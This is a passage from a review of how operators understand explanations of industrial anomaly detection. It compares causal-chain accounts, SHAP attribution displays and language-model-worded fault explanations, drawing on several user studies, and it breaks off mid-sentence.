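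*FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system that has no causal graph. It uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that is a common research benchmark. A statistical detector selects the six variables that contribute most to an anomaly. A language model then receives this feature attribution, with a description of the plant, and writes a causal account of what went wrong.

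The detector flagged 11 of 15 faults. Given a list of 15 possible causes, GPT-4o included the right one or a close equivalent in its top three for 7 of those 11 faults, and o1-preview did so for 9. Without the list, each model named a correct or related cause for 8. Both models are long out of date, but two of their mistakes would be hard for any model to avoid.

In one fault, the temperature of a feed stream was varying. Given the list, o1-preview attributed the fault to a slow decline in the chemical reaction and explained how this would produce all six deviations. In another fault, the reaction was in fact drifting. Without the list, both models attributed the fault to a shortage of one raw material, and o1-preview again explained all six deviations. A newer model would presumably reason better from the six variables, but it would still have only those six. The software chose them by size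 of contribution, which makes an explanation that fits them all less convincing.

### Where a chain goes wrong

A wrong or missing arrow changes the diagnosis. In the cooling example, if the arrow from low flow to high temperature is missing, neither alarm has an active cause, so the explanation lists two separate faults. If the arrow is reversed, the explanation gives the hot reactor as the cause of the low flow. A program could easily learn the reversed arrow from logs in which a tight temperature limit made the temperature alarm sound first. The diagnosis can also be wrong when an alarm is out of service. Without the temperature alarm, a graph of alarms alone has no active link between flow and pressure, so the simple rule treats high pressure as a second root.

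Even a correct graph can go out of date. Zan and colleagues assume that the causal links stay the same throughout the period they study, which seems optimistic for a plant that changes products or bypasses equipment during maintenance.

**Feedback loops** can prevent the rule from finding a root alarm. Suppose the reactor gets so hot that water boils in the cooling jacket and the steam obstructs the flow. Low flow now causes high temperature, and high temperature causes low flow. Every active alarm has an active cause, so none counts as a root alarm. Zan and colleagues forbid loops in their graph, and Xiao and colleagues penalise them. That guarantees a starting point but leaves out a causal link that exists in the plant. A graph with separate nodes for each moment can represent the loop (low flow at 10:00, high temperature at 10:02, lower flow at 10:04), but it is larger and depends on accurate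 timing.

**Two faults at once** can be mistaken for one when their effects overlap. Suppose the pump trips and a pressure-relief line is independently blocked. The high-pressure alarm has an active cause in the graph, so the software attributes it to the pump. The operator restarts the pump and the temperature falls, but the pressure stays high. The rule can return several roots if the faults set off separate branches of alarms, but not if one fault is downstream of the other. Some methods, such as the one in *Root Cause Analysis of Failures from Partial Causal Structures*, assume a single root cause. *MATERO-RCA* includes test events with two and three.

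**An unmeasured cause** can be missing from the chain or distort it. The pump trip was missing until the graph had a node for it. A hidden cause with two effects does more harm because it can create a false link. If power failures stop two unrelated pumps, their alarms will regularly appear together, and a program working from logs may draw an arrow from one to the other. Zan and colleagues have to assume that there are no such hidden common causes. Engineers can add nodes for power supplies and pumps, but they are unlikely to have added one for the scaffolder who shut off the air supply in Reg's plant. A careful explanation would then end with "the isolation valve closed, cause unknown", which is still useful.

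**A fluent explanation may not reflect the software's actual reasons for its verdict.** To prevent this, Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, used fixed detectors to decide whether an odd reading came from the process, the instrument or the data connection, and a language model only to word the verdict. Code then checked, among other things, that the text named the same cause as the detectors and contained no number absent from the evidence. Of 1,300 texts, 1,296 passed.

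Klymenko then read 50 of the accepted texts and found four that misdescribed the evidence, all from the same small model. Three of them described growing noise in a sensor as a constant bias. The checks also don't catch wrong verdicts. The detectors were wrong in 26 of 260 incidents, and every accepted text for those incidents repeated the error. Letting the small language models in this test decide instead would have been worse, since they got 47% to 59% right from the same evidence, compared with 90% for the detectors. This test also involved no operators.

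An explanation can also give the right cause but the wrong reasons. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that on OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark for software faults, many correctly identified root causes lacked proper grounding. An operator who checks only the named cause would miss this. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of language models diagnosing cloud-computing faults, checks the chain as well as the named cause. It tests whether each stated path follows connections that exist in a graph of the system, and looks for unsupported links and events in the wrong order.

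A control room could run the path check automatically before showing a text. The check would catch an invented link, but not a wrong arrow in the graph. To catch a wrong arrow, the operator needs other information to compare with the explanation. *JustDiag!* (2026) argues that operators should be able to inspect the evidence, the alternatives and any remaining contradictions. In the cooling example, this would mean adding the faulty sensor and its 8%, which would make the text longer.

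### Causal content and narrative form

The text about the pump differs from an attribution table in two ways. It has causal content, meaning it describes which event led to which, and narrative form, meaning it is connected prose. An explanation can have one without the other.

| | Causal content | No causal content |
|---|---|---|
| **Prose** | "The pump stopped, so cooling flow fell." | "Temperature contributed most to the score, followed by pressure." |
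| **Table or diagram** | Arrows from pump trip to high pressure | Attribution table |

*Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that produces the causal content and the prose separately. The first step creates a table of faults and required actions. A language model then turns each row into a short text for operators, using only the entries in that row. The text is easier to read than the table but adds no causal knowledge. A qualitative check found no invented equipment or faults.

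Prose doesn't always make a causal explanation easier to read. Twitchell and colleagues put a chat assistant on top of a causal graph of breadmaking and showed it to three modellers and one breadmaking researcher. The modellers found the answers too long, and one said "I kind of can't be bothered to read so many words". All four had time to spare and no alarms to handle, so operators in an alarm flood would probably be less patient. An arrow diagram of the cooling fault has the same causal content as the 46-word text and takes less time to read.

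Prose can also suggest causes that nobody has established. Xiao and colleagues warn that a language model may mistake the usual order of events in a text for causation. Human readers could make the same mistake with "Flow fell. The reactor heated up", which states only a sequence.

A causal story and an attribution table differ in both content and form, so if people do better with the story in an experiment, the reason could be the causal information, the prose, or both. Separating the effects of content and form would require another comparison, such as showing the same causal chain as prose and as a diagram, or the same attributions as prose and as a table.

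## How well people read attribution displays

Comprehension is what a person can correctly infer from an explanation, and researchers measure it with questions or tasks that have right answers. Four such tests matter for a control room, and the attribution table for the reactor that lost its cooling water would help operators with only two.

| Test | Question about the cooling fault | Right answer | Does the table help? |
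|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the model | Which reading raised the anomaly score most? | Reactor temperature | Yes |
| Forward simulation | The score is covered. What is it? | 0.80 | Yes |
| Naming the root cause | What failed first? | The cooling-water pump | No |
| Choosing the action | What should happen next? | Check the pump and restore the flow | No |

In forward simulation, a person sees the explanation but not the model's output, and tries to predict that output. With SHAP values, this can be done by adding the contributions to the baseline, which gives the score. Someone could do that without understanding the numbers, so a fair test would have to hide some of them. The last two tests are closer to the operator's job, but they also measure knowledge of the plant. An experienced operator might name the pump without an explanation, so the experimenter needs a comparison group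 that doesn't get one.

Self-rated understanding is a different measure from accurate reading, because someone can misread a table and still sincerely report that they understood it. The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* (2025), a guidebook from an EU-funded research project, reprints a questionnaire by Hoffman and colleagues in which users rate their agreement with nine statements, such as "The explanation was easy to understand", on a five-point scale.

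Researchers sometimes confuse perceived understanding with actual comprehension. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) treats perceived understandability as subjective, a matter of how well users think they have understood an explanation, yet it cites an earlier survey of such ratings as evidence that one display "significantly enhanced user comprehension". The survey may well have found the display that people liked best, but its ratings can't show that anyone understood it.

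### The flotation and pulp trial

In one industrial trial, researchers showed attribution displays to control-room operators and tried forward simulation with them. Eight of the fourteen participants worked in copper flotation, which separates copper minerals from crushed ore, and six worked in pulp making. *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024) reports what the operators said in interviews, and *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the test results.

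The model forecast copper recovery for the flotation operators and Kappa, a measure of how much lignin is left in the pulp, for the pulp operators. Its main explanation was a matrix of importance values, one for each sensor, which were weights from inside the forecasting model and not SHAP values. Such weights show how heavily the model draws on a sensor, but not whether the sensor pushed the forecast up or down. A second display showed which past moments the model had given weight to, and a third showed how precise its past forecasts had been. For safety reasons, the sessions took place in a separate room, and nobody had to deal with an alarm flood.

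The facilitators revealed one display at a time and asked the operators to say aloud what they saw. Most did not understand the importance matrix at first glance. Operators who knew less about AI commonly assumed that an important sensor had a causal effect on the forecast variable. Some pulp operators were therefore puzzled that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. Kappa's recent value is a good predictor of its next value because the process is slow, but it makes no sense to say that Kappa causes itself. The flotation matrix also included inputs that exist only in the model, such as the day of the month, and the operators could not see why they were there.

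The model could only forecast, but most operators thought it could adjust the important inputs by itself to improve the results, and a few thought it could change the process directly, for instance by adding reagents. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the operators were thinking of the automatic controls they already use. This mistake could be dangerous in an alarm flood, because an operator who believes the software is already correcting the problem has less reason to act.

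For the forward simulation, the facilitators covered a new forecast with paper and asked the operators to point to where they thought it lay and say how much it would rise or fall. The operators could use all the explanations, but only 2 of 7 pulp operators and 2 of 6 flotation operators relied on the importance matrix or the attention display. These four had also shown a better understanding of the explanations earlier in the session. The others looked at the sensors they normally check and predicted the process as they would on shift.

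The participant counts differ slightly. Brorsson and colleagues report results for seven pulp operators and six flotation operators, but six pulp operators and eight flotation operators took part. They also write that all eight flotation operators struggled to find the right information during this task. On the reported figures, about a third of the operators (4 of 13) used the explanations, and correcting the counts would probably not change that share much.

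The result is harder to interpret. An operator who ignored the matrix may have misunderstood it, or understood it but had a better method, since the task closely resembled the operators' daily work of judging where the process is heading. The display also lacked some sensors that the flotation operators normally rely on, which complicates the result further. Brorsson and colleagues recommend that future tests balance cases in which the model is right with cases in which it is wrong, because when the model is right, an operator can match its forecast by predicting the process without understanding the explanation. They also report which information the operators used but not how close the predictions came, so the trial provides no comprehension score.

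### Taking importance for cause

The causal misreading is understandable because operators troubleshoot by looking for patterns across sensors that could explain a deviation. The EXPLAIN Project guidebook notes that feature importance often rests on correlations, whereas operators think about causal relationships between parts of the process. An operator who is looking for a cause can easily take a ranked list of sensors next to an abnormal score as the answer.

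*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) traces part of the problem to the form of the explanation. A feature attribution reads like a statement that the output is high *because* an input has a certain value, which is roughly true of the model. In the paper's example, a model predicts a high risk of long-term unemployment for a jobseeker because the person is over 55. A caseworker could easily conclude that being over 55 causes long-term unemployment, which the explanation does not establish.

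Sarpong and Commey list causal misreadings that have appeared in published applied papers, so operators are not alone in this. One misreading is that a feature that is more important to the model also matters more to the underlying phenomenon. In the cooling example, that would make temperature more important to the fault than the flow of water. Another is that a SHAP value predicts how the output will change when the input does. The cooling example contradicts even the more cautious claim that removing a reading changes the score by its SHAP value. Pressure has a SHAP value of 0.25, so one might expect the score without the pressure reading to be 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. The model's actual score without it is 0.60, because the SHAP value is an average over all the orders in which the readings could arrive.

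In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for people without technical training, participants used importance scores to decide which features to act on first. The scores are a reasonable guide to what to check, but an operator who misread them as a guide to what to fix would work on the reactor's temperature and pressure while the pump was still stopped.

A few minutes of training might help, though the evidence is mixed. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), an interview study, several cardiovascular professionals found the labels on a SHAP chart unclear, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. A brief explanation cleared this up, and most then described the chart as intuitive. In the flotation and pulp trial, operators sometimes mistook the intervals showing past forecast precision for the acceptable range of the process. The facilitators corrected them, but the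 operators generally still did not use the intervals to judge the forecast. Unfamiliar labels are probably easier to explain than unfamiliar ideas, such as the idea that a feature can be important to the model without being a cause.

### Operators who liked the chart

Five operators from the coal-fired power station at Boxberg, Germany, were much more positive about a similar display. Dix, Koltermann and colleagues interviewed them at the company's training centre in September 2023, as described in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*. The interviewees ranged from trainees with a few months' experience to people with 40 years at the plant. Some were field operators, who go out to inspect and repair equipment. The study was also an industrial trial without a causal-chain explanation.

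The decision aid was an autoencoder, and its dashboard showed each sensor's share of the reconstruction error in a ring chart. The operators also saw similar past anomalies, a sensor's actual trend next to its expected one, and related alarms. They rated each element from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful"). The ring chart was rated the most helpful explanation, and all five operators gave it a 4 because it showed where to send a field operator.

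When something goes wrong at Boxberg, much of the operators' work is narrowing down where the problem is. They have to follow dozens or even hundreds of signals across several screens, and some faults only become clear when someone standing next to the machine hears an odd noise. A chart that highlights two or three sensors could save a good deal of walking even if it doesn't identify the cause, as long as the cause is near those sensors.

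These ratings come from people who know the job and show what they valued, but not whether they read the chart correctly. Each interview lasted about 15 minutes, followed a presentation to the whole group, and collected ratings and comments. The operators had no comprehension test and no fault to diagnose, so the interviews would not have revealed whether any of the five mistook the largest share of the error for the root cause, as operators in the flotation and pulp trial did with importance.

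The chart's labels could also be an obstacle, because they were plant sensor codes that experienced control-room operators can read but a young field operator may not recognise at first glance. After the interviews, the researchers added a component that decodes the names and a short text summary of the numbers, an idea that had come up in the discussions. The operators therefore never assessed the text, so their preference for the chart is not evidence that they prefer charts to prose. The EXPLAIN Project guidebook lists the text under the results of the user evaluation, as something "believed to be valuable", but reports no ratings of it.

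A later study at a pulp mill had a similar strength and gap. In *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (2025), Zhang, Methnani and colleagues gave five operators a bar chart of sensor importance and five past situations in which Kappa had ended up in the desired range. All five rated their understanding of the chart at six on a seven-point scale. Four said the two explanations together had improved their understanding most. But for deciding what adjustment to make, three chose the past situations alone and one chose both.

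The sessions included five questions with right answers, but the published results don't include scores for them. The only example given, about when a value was lowest or highest, tests whether someone can read a trend, not whether they understand importance. The facilitators also helped with the answers. Some sensor names in the prototype were wrong, and the researchers warned the operators about this and told them to treat it as a mock-up. The high ratings were therefore probably for the general idea of the chart, and they are weak evidence that anyone drew correct conclusions about the mill.

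All three studies with operators came from the EXPLAIN project and had ABB researchers as co-authors, so they are less independent of one another than three unrelated trials would be. Interviews from another field suggest that the pattern is not limited to that project.

Eriksson and Grov, in *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), interviewed ten people at a security operations centre, where analysts review alerts about possible attacks on computer networks. Each saw a table of the three inputs that had contributed most to an alert, once according to SHAP and once according to LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single prediction. One analyst said the tables showed values "I never would have thought of checking" and sped up the work by letting analysts start with the most important ones. As a group, though, the interviewees saw no time saving in analysis compared with a conventional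 rule-based alert, and Eriksson and Grov did not time them. The interviewees did not think the explanations were sufficient for making a decision, and many wanted more information about the model than SHAP or LIME could provide.

People who want a recommendation may be even less willing to read the details. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) reports that experts consistently skipped the attribution breakdown and went straight to the final advice. One reviewer could not follow a section on what the SHAP values meant. The researchers removed the raw values and rounded the remaining numbers, for example from 166.8 bar to 165 bar.

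### Which display people read best

Two larger studies compared several ways of displaying attributions, using questions to test comprehension. Neither involved plant operators or causal-chain explanations, so they can only show which attribution display people understand best.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, recruited 818 people online, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning. In the first part, 438 of them each saw one of six displays, which explained a model's decisions about seven loan scenarios. They had to work out whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed towards yes or no. The displays shared the same ordering and contribution values where possible, so that differences in scores would come from the design.

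| Display | What it looks like | Comprehension score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars, with a table of features | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Bars that build up to the output | 39.7 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | One bar divided into contributions | 38.7 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | Coloured table of contributions | 36.3 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | Graphs of the output as one feature changes | 23.9 | 58.3 |
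| Anchors | An if-then rule with examples | 23.0 | 53.9 |

People did slightly worse with the table of contributions than with the three bar displays. The gap was much larger between these four displays and the last two, in which people had to infer how much each feature mattered. However, the questions favoured the first four because they asked about the size and direction of contributions, which those displays print. When the researchers added explicit values to the ceteris-paribus profiles in a follow-up experiment, comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. For a control room, showing the contributions therefore looks more important than choosing between a table and a bar chart. But the loan model had only a handful of inputs, and a table for a plant could have dozens of rows.

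People judged their own comprehension poorly. The correlation between self-rated and tested comprehension was 0.33, so the ratings accounted for only about 11% of the variation in test scores. This is some reason for caution about the Boxberg and pulp-mill ratings, although operators who know their plant may judge their own comprehension better than online participants working with an unfamiliar loan model.

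People who understood the loan model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28 between comprehension and trust. The model was biased, recommending loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set, and people who understood it better were more likely to notice. After accounting for how biased people thought the model was, Kaufman and colleagues found no significant direct link between comprehension and trust, so the correlation doesn't show that understanding a model generally makes people distrust it. When they swapped in a fairer model, trust rose by 0.44 standard deviations. Similarly, an operator who reads an attribution table well might rightly lose trust in a warning on seeing that it depends on a faulty sensor. High trust is therefore poor evidence that people have understood an explanation.

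A study with clinicians separated comprehension from preference more directly. *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk*, a trade-press summary, describes how Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues (2026) tested three SHAP displays. The model used six hours of an intensive-care patient's data to estimate the risk that the patient would need a breathing tube within the next hour. This task resembles control-room work more than a loan decision does, because the clinicians had to follow several measurements over time. In an online survey, 206 clinicians answered seven comprehension questions and rated the displays.

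| SHAP display | Correct answers | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Force plot | 92% | 30% |
| Bar chart | 90% | 15% |
| Heatmap | 76% | about 55% |

The clinicians liked the heatmap best and rated it highest for usefulness and ease of use, but it had the lowest comprehension score. It showed the patient's measurements and the SHAP values together, while the other two formats left clinicians to combine them. The difference in accuracy may partly reflect harder questions. The average across all formats was 78%, so close to the heatmap's own score that most of the seven questions were probably about the heatmap. Still, a designer who asked only about preferences would have chosen the heatmap without learning that clinicians got about a quarter of the answers wrong.

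### Liked, useful and misread

A display can help an operator search for the cause of a fault even when the operator misreads it. Suppose an operator wrongly concludes from the cooling table that the high temperature caused the fault. This still gives the operator a reason to open the temperature trend and compare it with related sensors, and the flow trend then shows that the water failed before the reactor heated up. The table was a useful starting point, so the operator would have good reason to call it helpful in an interview.

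The operators in the flotation and pulp trial did something like this. Because of the importance matrix, they looked at high-ranking sensors first, even though many had misunderstood it, and they spent much of their time comparing sensors to make sense of the forecast. In their normal work, they plot several variables on one graph for the same purpose. At the pulp mill, nearly all the operators extensively used a panel for comparing current and past readings. Such habits give operators a chance to catch a causal misreading before acting on it.

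People may also like a display because it agrees with them. One of the cardiovascular professionals in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* approved of a SHAP chart because its top feature was the one they would have guessed, and participants in *EUCA* also checked importance scores against their own judgement. Agreement is some evidence that the model is sensible. But an operator would expect to see a hot reactor at the top of the cooling table, so the ranking could seem convincing even with the pump missing from it.

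Nobody has tested this during an alarm flood. Comparing trends to correct a misreading takes time, and is likely to be one of the first things an operator gives up when alarms arrive every few seconds.

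## Comprehension when causal explanations are compared with other formats

No published study has compared the two formats among control-room operators, so the evidence on comprehension comes from other settings, such as house prices, a strategy game, hospital admissions and loans.

The closest work in process control, *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026), explains the decisions of automatic controllers that choose each action by predicting how the process will behave. In its greenhouse example, the controller starts cooling at 22°C, although the limit is 25°C, because forecast sunshine would push the temperature to 28°C. An attribution to the present readings omits the forecast. Experts rated the causal explanations 3.43 out of 5 for clarity and 3.29 for accuracy. Software also compared each explanation with an annotated answer, and scored the causal explanations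 higher than those from LIME (0.478 against 0.311). Neither result measures comprehension, because a clarity rating doesn't test what a reader understood, and a text can match the annotated answer and still confuse people.

### A causal diagram against SHAP charts

Hoque and Mueller (2021), in *Outcome-Explorer*, ran the closest test of the two formats. The 18 participants were aged 19 to 35, and none had expertise in machine learning. Each used both displays, one with a model of house prices and the other with a model of diabetes, in varying order. A session lasted about an hour, including practice.

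One display was a causal diagram with a knob on each variable. The other had boxes for typing in new values and two SHAP charts. One chart showed each variable's overall importance, and the other showed each variable's contribution to the current prediction. Both displays used the same causal model to make predictions.

In a typical task, people had to lower a predicted house price from $35,000 to $25,000 with as few and as small changes as possible. Hoque and Mueller measured understanding by counting how often people changed inputs that could not affect the outcome. In the cooling example, flow affects pressure only through temperature, so if a user fixes the temperature by hand, changing the flow no longer affects the predicted pressure. The diagram showed this by fading the arrows into any variable the user had fixed, while the SHAP charts gave an importance of zero to an input that no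 longer had any effect.

| Average per person | SHAP charts | Causal diagram | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to inputs with no effect | 5.68 | 3.00 | Yes |
| All changes | 12.74 | 10.21 | No |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 4.34 | 6.11 | Yes |
| Self-rated ease of use (1–7) | 5.08 | 5.96 | Yes |

With the diagram, people made 47% fewer wasted changes than with SHAP, and the total size of those changes was 36% smaller. People spent slightly longer with the diagram on average, but the difference was not significant, and Hoque and Mueller give no times in minutes. Trust was about equal. Subtracting the wasted changes from the total leaves 7.06 useful changes with SHAP and 7.21 with the diagram, so the diagram reduced wasted changes but not the number of useful changes people made to reach the target.

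Some of this gain may have come from the diagram's interactive features rather than its causal content. Both displays let users change inputs, so that ability cannot explain the gain. But only the diagram had fading arrows, which marked exactly the inputs that the main measure counted. A SHAP display that greyed out every input with zero importance might have closed much of the gap, and a printed causal diagram might have had a smaller lead. Neither version was tested, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from the causal content itself.

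People saw the zeros in the SHAP charts but changed those inputs anyway, speculating that they might start to matter later or act indirectly through other variables. They were wrong about this model. The same suspicion would be justified for an operator reading the cooling table, where the reading nearest the root cause comes last.

People without technical training could use a causal diagram to work out which changes would have no effect, which is encouraging for control rooms. An operator might see from a diagram that venting the reactor won't bring back the cooling water. But conditions were much easier than in an alarm flood. Hoque and Mueller limited their diagrams to about seven variables, and participants had no fault to deal with. The diagram was also the model itself, so it could not be wrong about the model, whereas a diagram of a plant can have wrong arrows. The study doesn't show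 whether people would notice them.

A smaller and newer study found a difference in the same direction. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) asked eight experienced strategy-game players to predict what would happen a few steps later in a game played by a trained AI agent. All eight chose the right answer when they had a causal diagram of how the numbers of different units affected one another. Only four did when they had SHAP values, although with these they could also look back at earlier moments of the game. Each player used both displays, on different questions, so four players did better with the diagram and none did worse. If the displays were equally good, all four differences would still favour the same display one time in eight by chance.

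Zhang and colleagues present the result as exploratory. It is also not fully independent of the earlier result, because Mueller co-authored both studies and the researchers tested their own tools in both.

A game is more like a plant than a house price is, because its state keeps changing and one event leads to another. It also has feedback loops. One player could not understand how two types of unit could each reduce the other, until the experimenter explained that producing more of one left less for the other. A plant's control system has many such loops, and an operator in an alarm flood would have nobody to explain them.

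### A network that clinicians disliked

Clinicians in one study preferred SHAP and disliked one diagram, although that diagram was not a causal chain. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, judged predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital or could stay at home. Each clinician saw ten real cases, each with three explanations: SHAP values, a decision tree that can be read as if-then rules, and a Bayesian network.

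The clinicians rated each explanation from 1 to 6 for how understandable it was and how much it helped them decide. SHAP scored highest on both ratings and the Bayesian network scored lowest. Infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of cases. Emergency doctors preferred SHAP in 44% and the decision tree in 36%. Two clinicians thought aloud while they worked. Both spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP explanation, between 20 and 30 on the network, and over 30 on the tree. They often skipped the network.

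This is weak evidence against causal chains. The arrows in a Bayesian network need not represent causes, and Bergomi and colleagues list causal models among the methods they did not test. The network also explained its own prediction, while SHAP and the tree explained a different model's, so the clinicians were not comparing three explanations of the same prediction. Poor instruction may also have contributed, since their only training in reading the displays was a recorded video.

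The study also didn't test whether the clinicians read the explanations correctly. They agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half of the predictions were wrong, so they may not have read the explanations closely. They answered after seeing all three explanations, so this result can't be attributed to any single format.

Arrows alone don't make a diagram easy to read, and that probably applies to operators too. Familiarity may matter more than arrows. The emergency doctor who thought aloud liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts emergency doctors already use. For an operator, the equivalent might be a causal chain drawn on the plant's own process diagram, but this study tested nothing like it.

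### Knowing what to change

An operator needs to know what to do about a fault, but an explanation can make people feel they know when they don't. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021), 400 adults in France imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. One group of 100 got no explanation. The others got Shapley values, a counterfactual explanation (which describes what would have changed the outcome), or a points table that showed the whole decision rule. They rated their understanding and then answered questions that had correct answers, two on each topic.

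| Explanation | Which facts counted for or against? (right answers out of 2) | "I have the means to change the outcome" (agreement, 1–7) | How should you change the request? (right answers out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 3.97 | 0.49 |
| Shapley values | 1.52 | 4.46 | 0.55 |
| Counterfactual | 1.16 | 4.86 | 1.05 |
| Points table | 1.36 | 4.84 | 1.36 |

Shapley values worked well for showing which facts counted for or against the applicant. They also made people feel more able to change the outcome, but on the test those people did no better than the group with no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that people mistake a ranking of the inputs for enough information to act on, though the ranking doesn't show what the model would do with different inputs.

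The answer to one of the two questions about changing the request was unusually hard to guess, because most people would hardly expect that asking for a larger loan, 3,500 euros instead of 1,500, would help. The results are preliminary, and no group received a causal chain. Operators would probably be misled less often than loan applicants because they know what their valves and pumps do. Still, the large contribution listed for reactor pressure in the cooling table could encourage the same mistake.

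People given the counterfactual explanation did worse than people given no explanation when they had to predict the algorithm's answer to a different request. On average, they got 0.56 of two questions right, compared with 0.78 for people with no explanation. Knowing one way to reverse one decision seems to have drawn their attention away from everything else. An operator might likewise learn how to end one upset without learning much that helps with the next.

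Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones. Their 127 participants predicted whether an app would judge a person to be over the alcohol limit for driving. They practised on 40 cases, seeing the right answer and an explanation after each, and then judged 40 more without help. A control group saw only a statement of the outcome.

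| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, but by fewer than two correct answers in 40. The causal group fell between them and did not differ significantly from either. People rated counterfactual explanations as clearly more satisfying and trustworthy than causal ones, although the two groups had learned almost the same amount.

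The causal explanations in this experiment gave very little information, however. "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units" names one cause and one effect, and the number of units was already on the screen. That is closer to the top row of an attribution table, written as a sentence, than to a causal chain. The counterfactual version added new information by saying that John would have been under the limit with 3 units. Warren and colleagues also attribute the low ratings to this difference. The experiment therefore shows that the word "because" adds little by itself, but not how people would do with an account of several linked events.

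In a plant, causal and counterfactual explanations also overlap. "If the pump had kept running, the reactor would not have overheated" is a counterfactual, but software can produce it reliably only if it has a model of the causal chain. Software that has only the anomaly model could produce "if the temperature reading had been normal, the score would have been lower", which may be true but doesn't help the operator.

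Whichever explanation they saw, participants improved with practice on cases that depended on a fact with two possible values, such as a full or empty stomach, but not on cases that depended on an amount, such as body weight. Operators may therefore learn more easily from "the pump stopped" than from a list of how far each reading has moved. But participants had 80 cases to learn from, and an operator may meet a particular fault once in a career.

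Whether people prefer causal or counterfactual explanations depends on the situation. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people six puzzling events in automated homes and offices, such as a speaker that was unexpectedly on. For each event, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation. They preferred causal explanations under time pressure and found their wording much clearer (4.24 out of 5, against 2.94). They preferred counterfactual explanations when they wanted to change the situation and the explanation described something they could do. They rated the content of the two kinds about the same.

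These preferences conflict for an operator in an alarm flood, who is short of time and wants to change the situation. Some of them may also be due to the particular texts used. The only reason one causal explanation gave for a speaker being off was that no rule had run, and almost any alternative would look good next to that. Trapp and colleagues did not test comprehension, and they told participants that every explanation was correct, an assurance operators do not have.

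A short text could serve both needs by stating the action first, then the cause. The explanations in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* open with one sentence on what to do, because experts had been skipping ahead to find it.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

People can also make the right decision without understanding why it is right. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 analysts at a security operations centre in Europe. This was a field study that did not include a decision aid or compare formats. Each analyst had 30 minutes to classify six cases from the centre's records as real threats or false alarms and write down the reason for each decision.

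The analysts judged 60 of 72 cases correctly, or 83%. For 22 of those 60 they also gave a correct explanation. The abstract puts this at 39% of the explanations provided, which is right only for the 57 explanations that accompanied a correct verdict. The analysts also explained nine of their wrong verdicts, and counting those brings the share down to a third. As a share of all 72 decisions it is 31%. (The results for individual analysts add up to 23 correct explanations instead of 22, which hardly changes these figures.)

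Part of the gap between 83% and 39% comes from the tasks. A verdict has only two options, and four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who dismissed every case would have scored 67%. A written reason is harder to guess. Moosmann and colleagues also graded strictly, rejecting answers such as "everything is normal". They accept that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly.

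Even so, grading does not easily explain the differences between cases. In one case, a firewall rule for software developers had set off the alarms. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed the alarms, but only one could explain why. In another, a scheduled security scan had set off the alarms, and all 12 analysts dismissed them, eight with a correct reason. In that case, a single entry in the centre's equipment database identified the machine responsible. After the exercise, analysts often complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the database. They had not managed to find and combine it in about five minutes per case. More experienced or more confident analysts did not reliably give better explanations.

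Operators have a similar handicap in an alarm flood, when the evidence is spread over many screens. A causal-chain explanation could in principle assemble that evidence for them, but no analyst in this study had one. The analysts also had a different job from operators. They only had to sort real threats from false alarms, one case at a time, whereas an operator has to trace a physical disturbance while it is still spreading.

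In the first few minutes, the operator may not need to know the cause. Shutting down an overheating reactor can be the right decision whether a pump has tripped, a valve has closed or a pipe has burst. The cause matters when the operator wants to restart. An experiment that records only whether operators took the right action would therefore miss much of what a causal explanation is supposed to add. Experimenters would also need to ask operators what had failed. Unlike the analysts, operators can check an explanation against how the plant responds to their actions. If the pump is running again and the cooling flow stays low, an explanation that blamed the pump was wrong or incomplete.

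## Attribution values rewritten as prose

The attribution table for the cooling fault fits into two sentences:

> The anomaly score is 0.80, compared with 0.10 when no readings are known. High reactor temperature contributed most to the increase (0.35), followed by high reactor pressure (0.25) and low cooling-water flow (0.10).

Everything here comes from the table, and nothing in it is about what caused what in the plant. Someone who wanted it to read more smoothly might write this instead:

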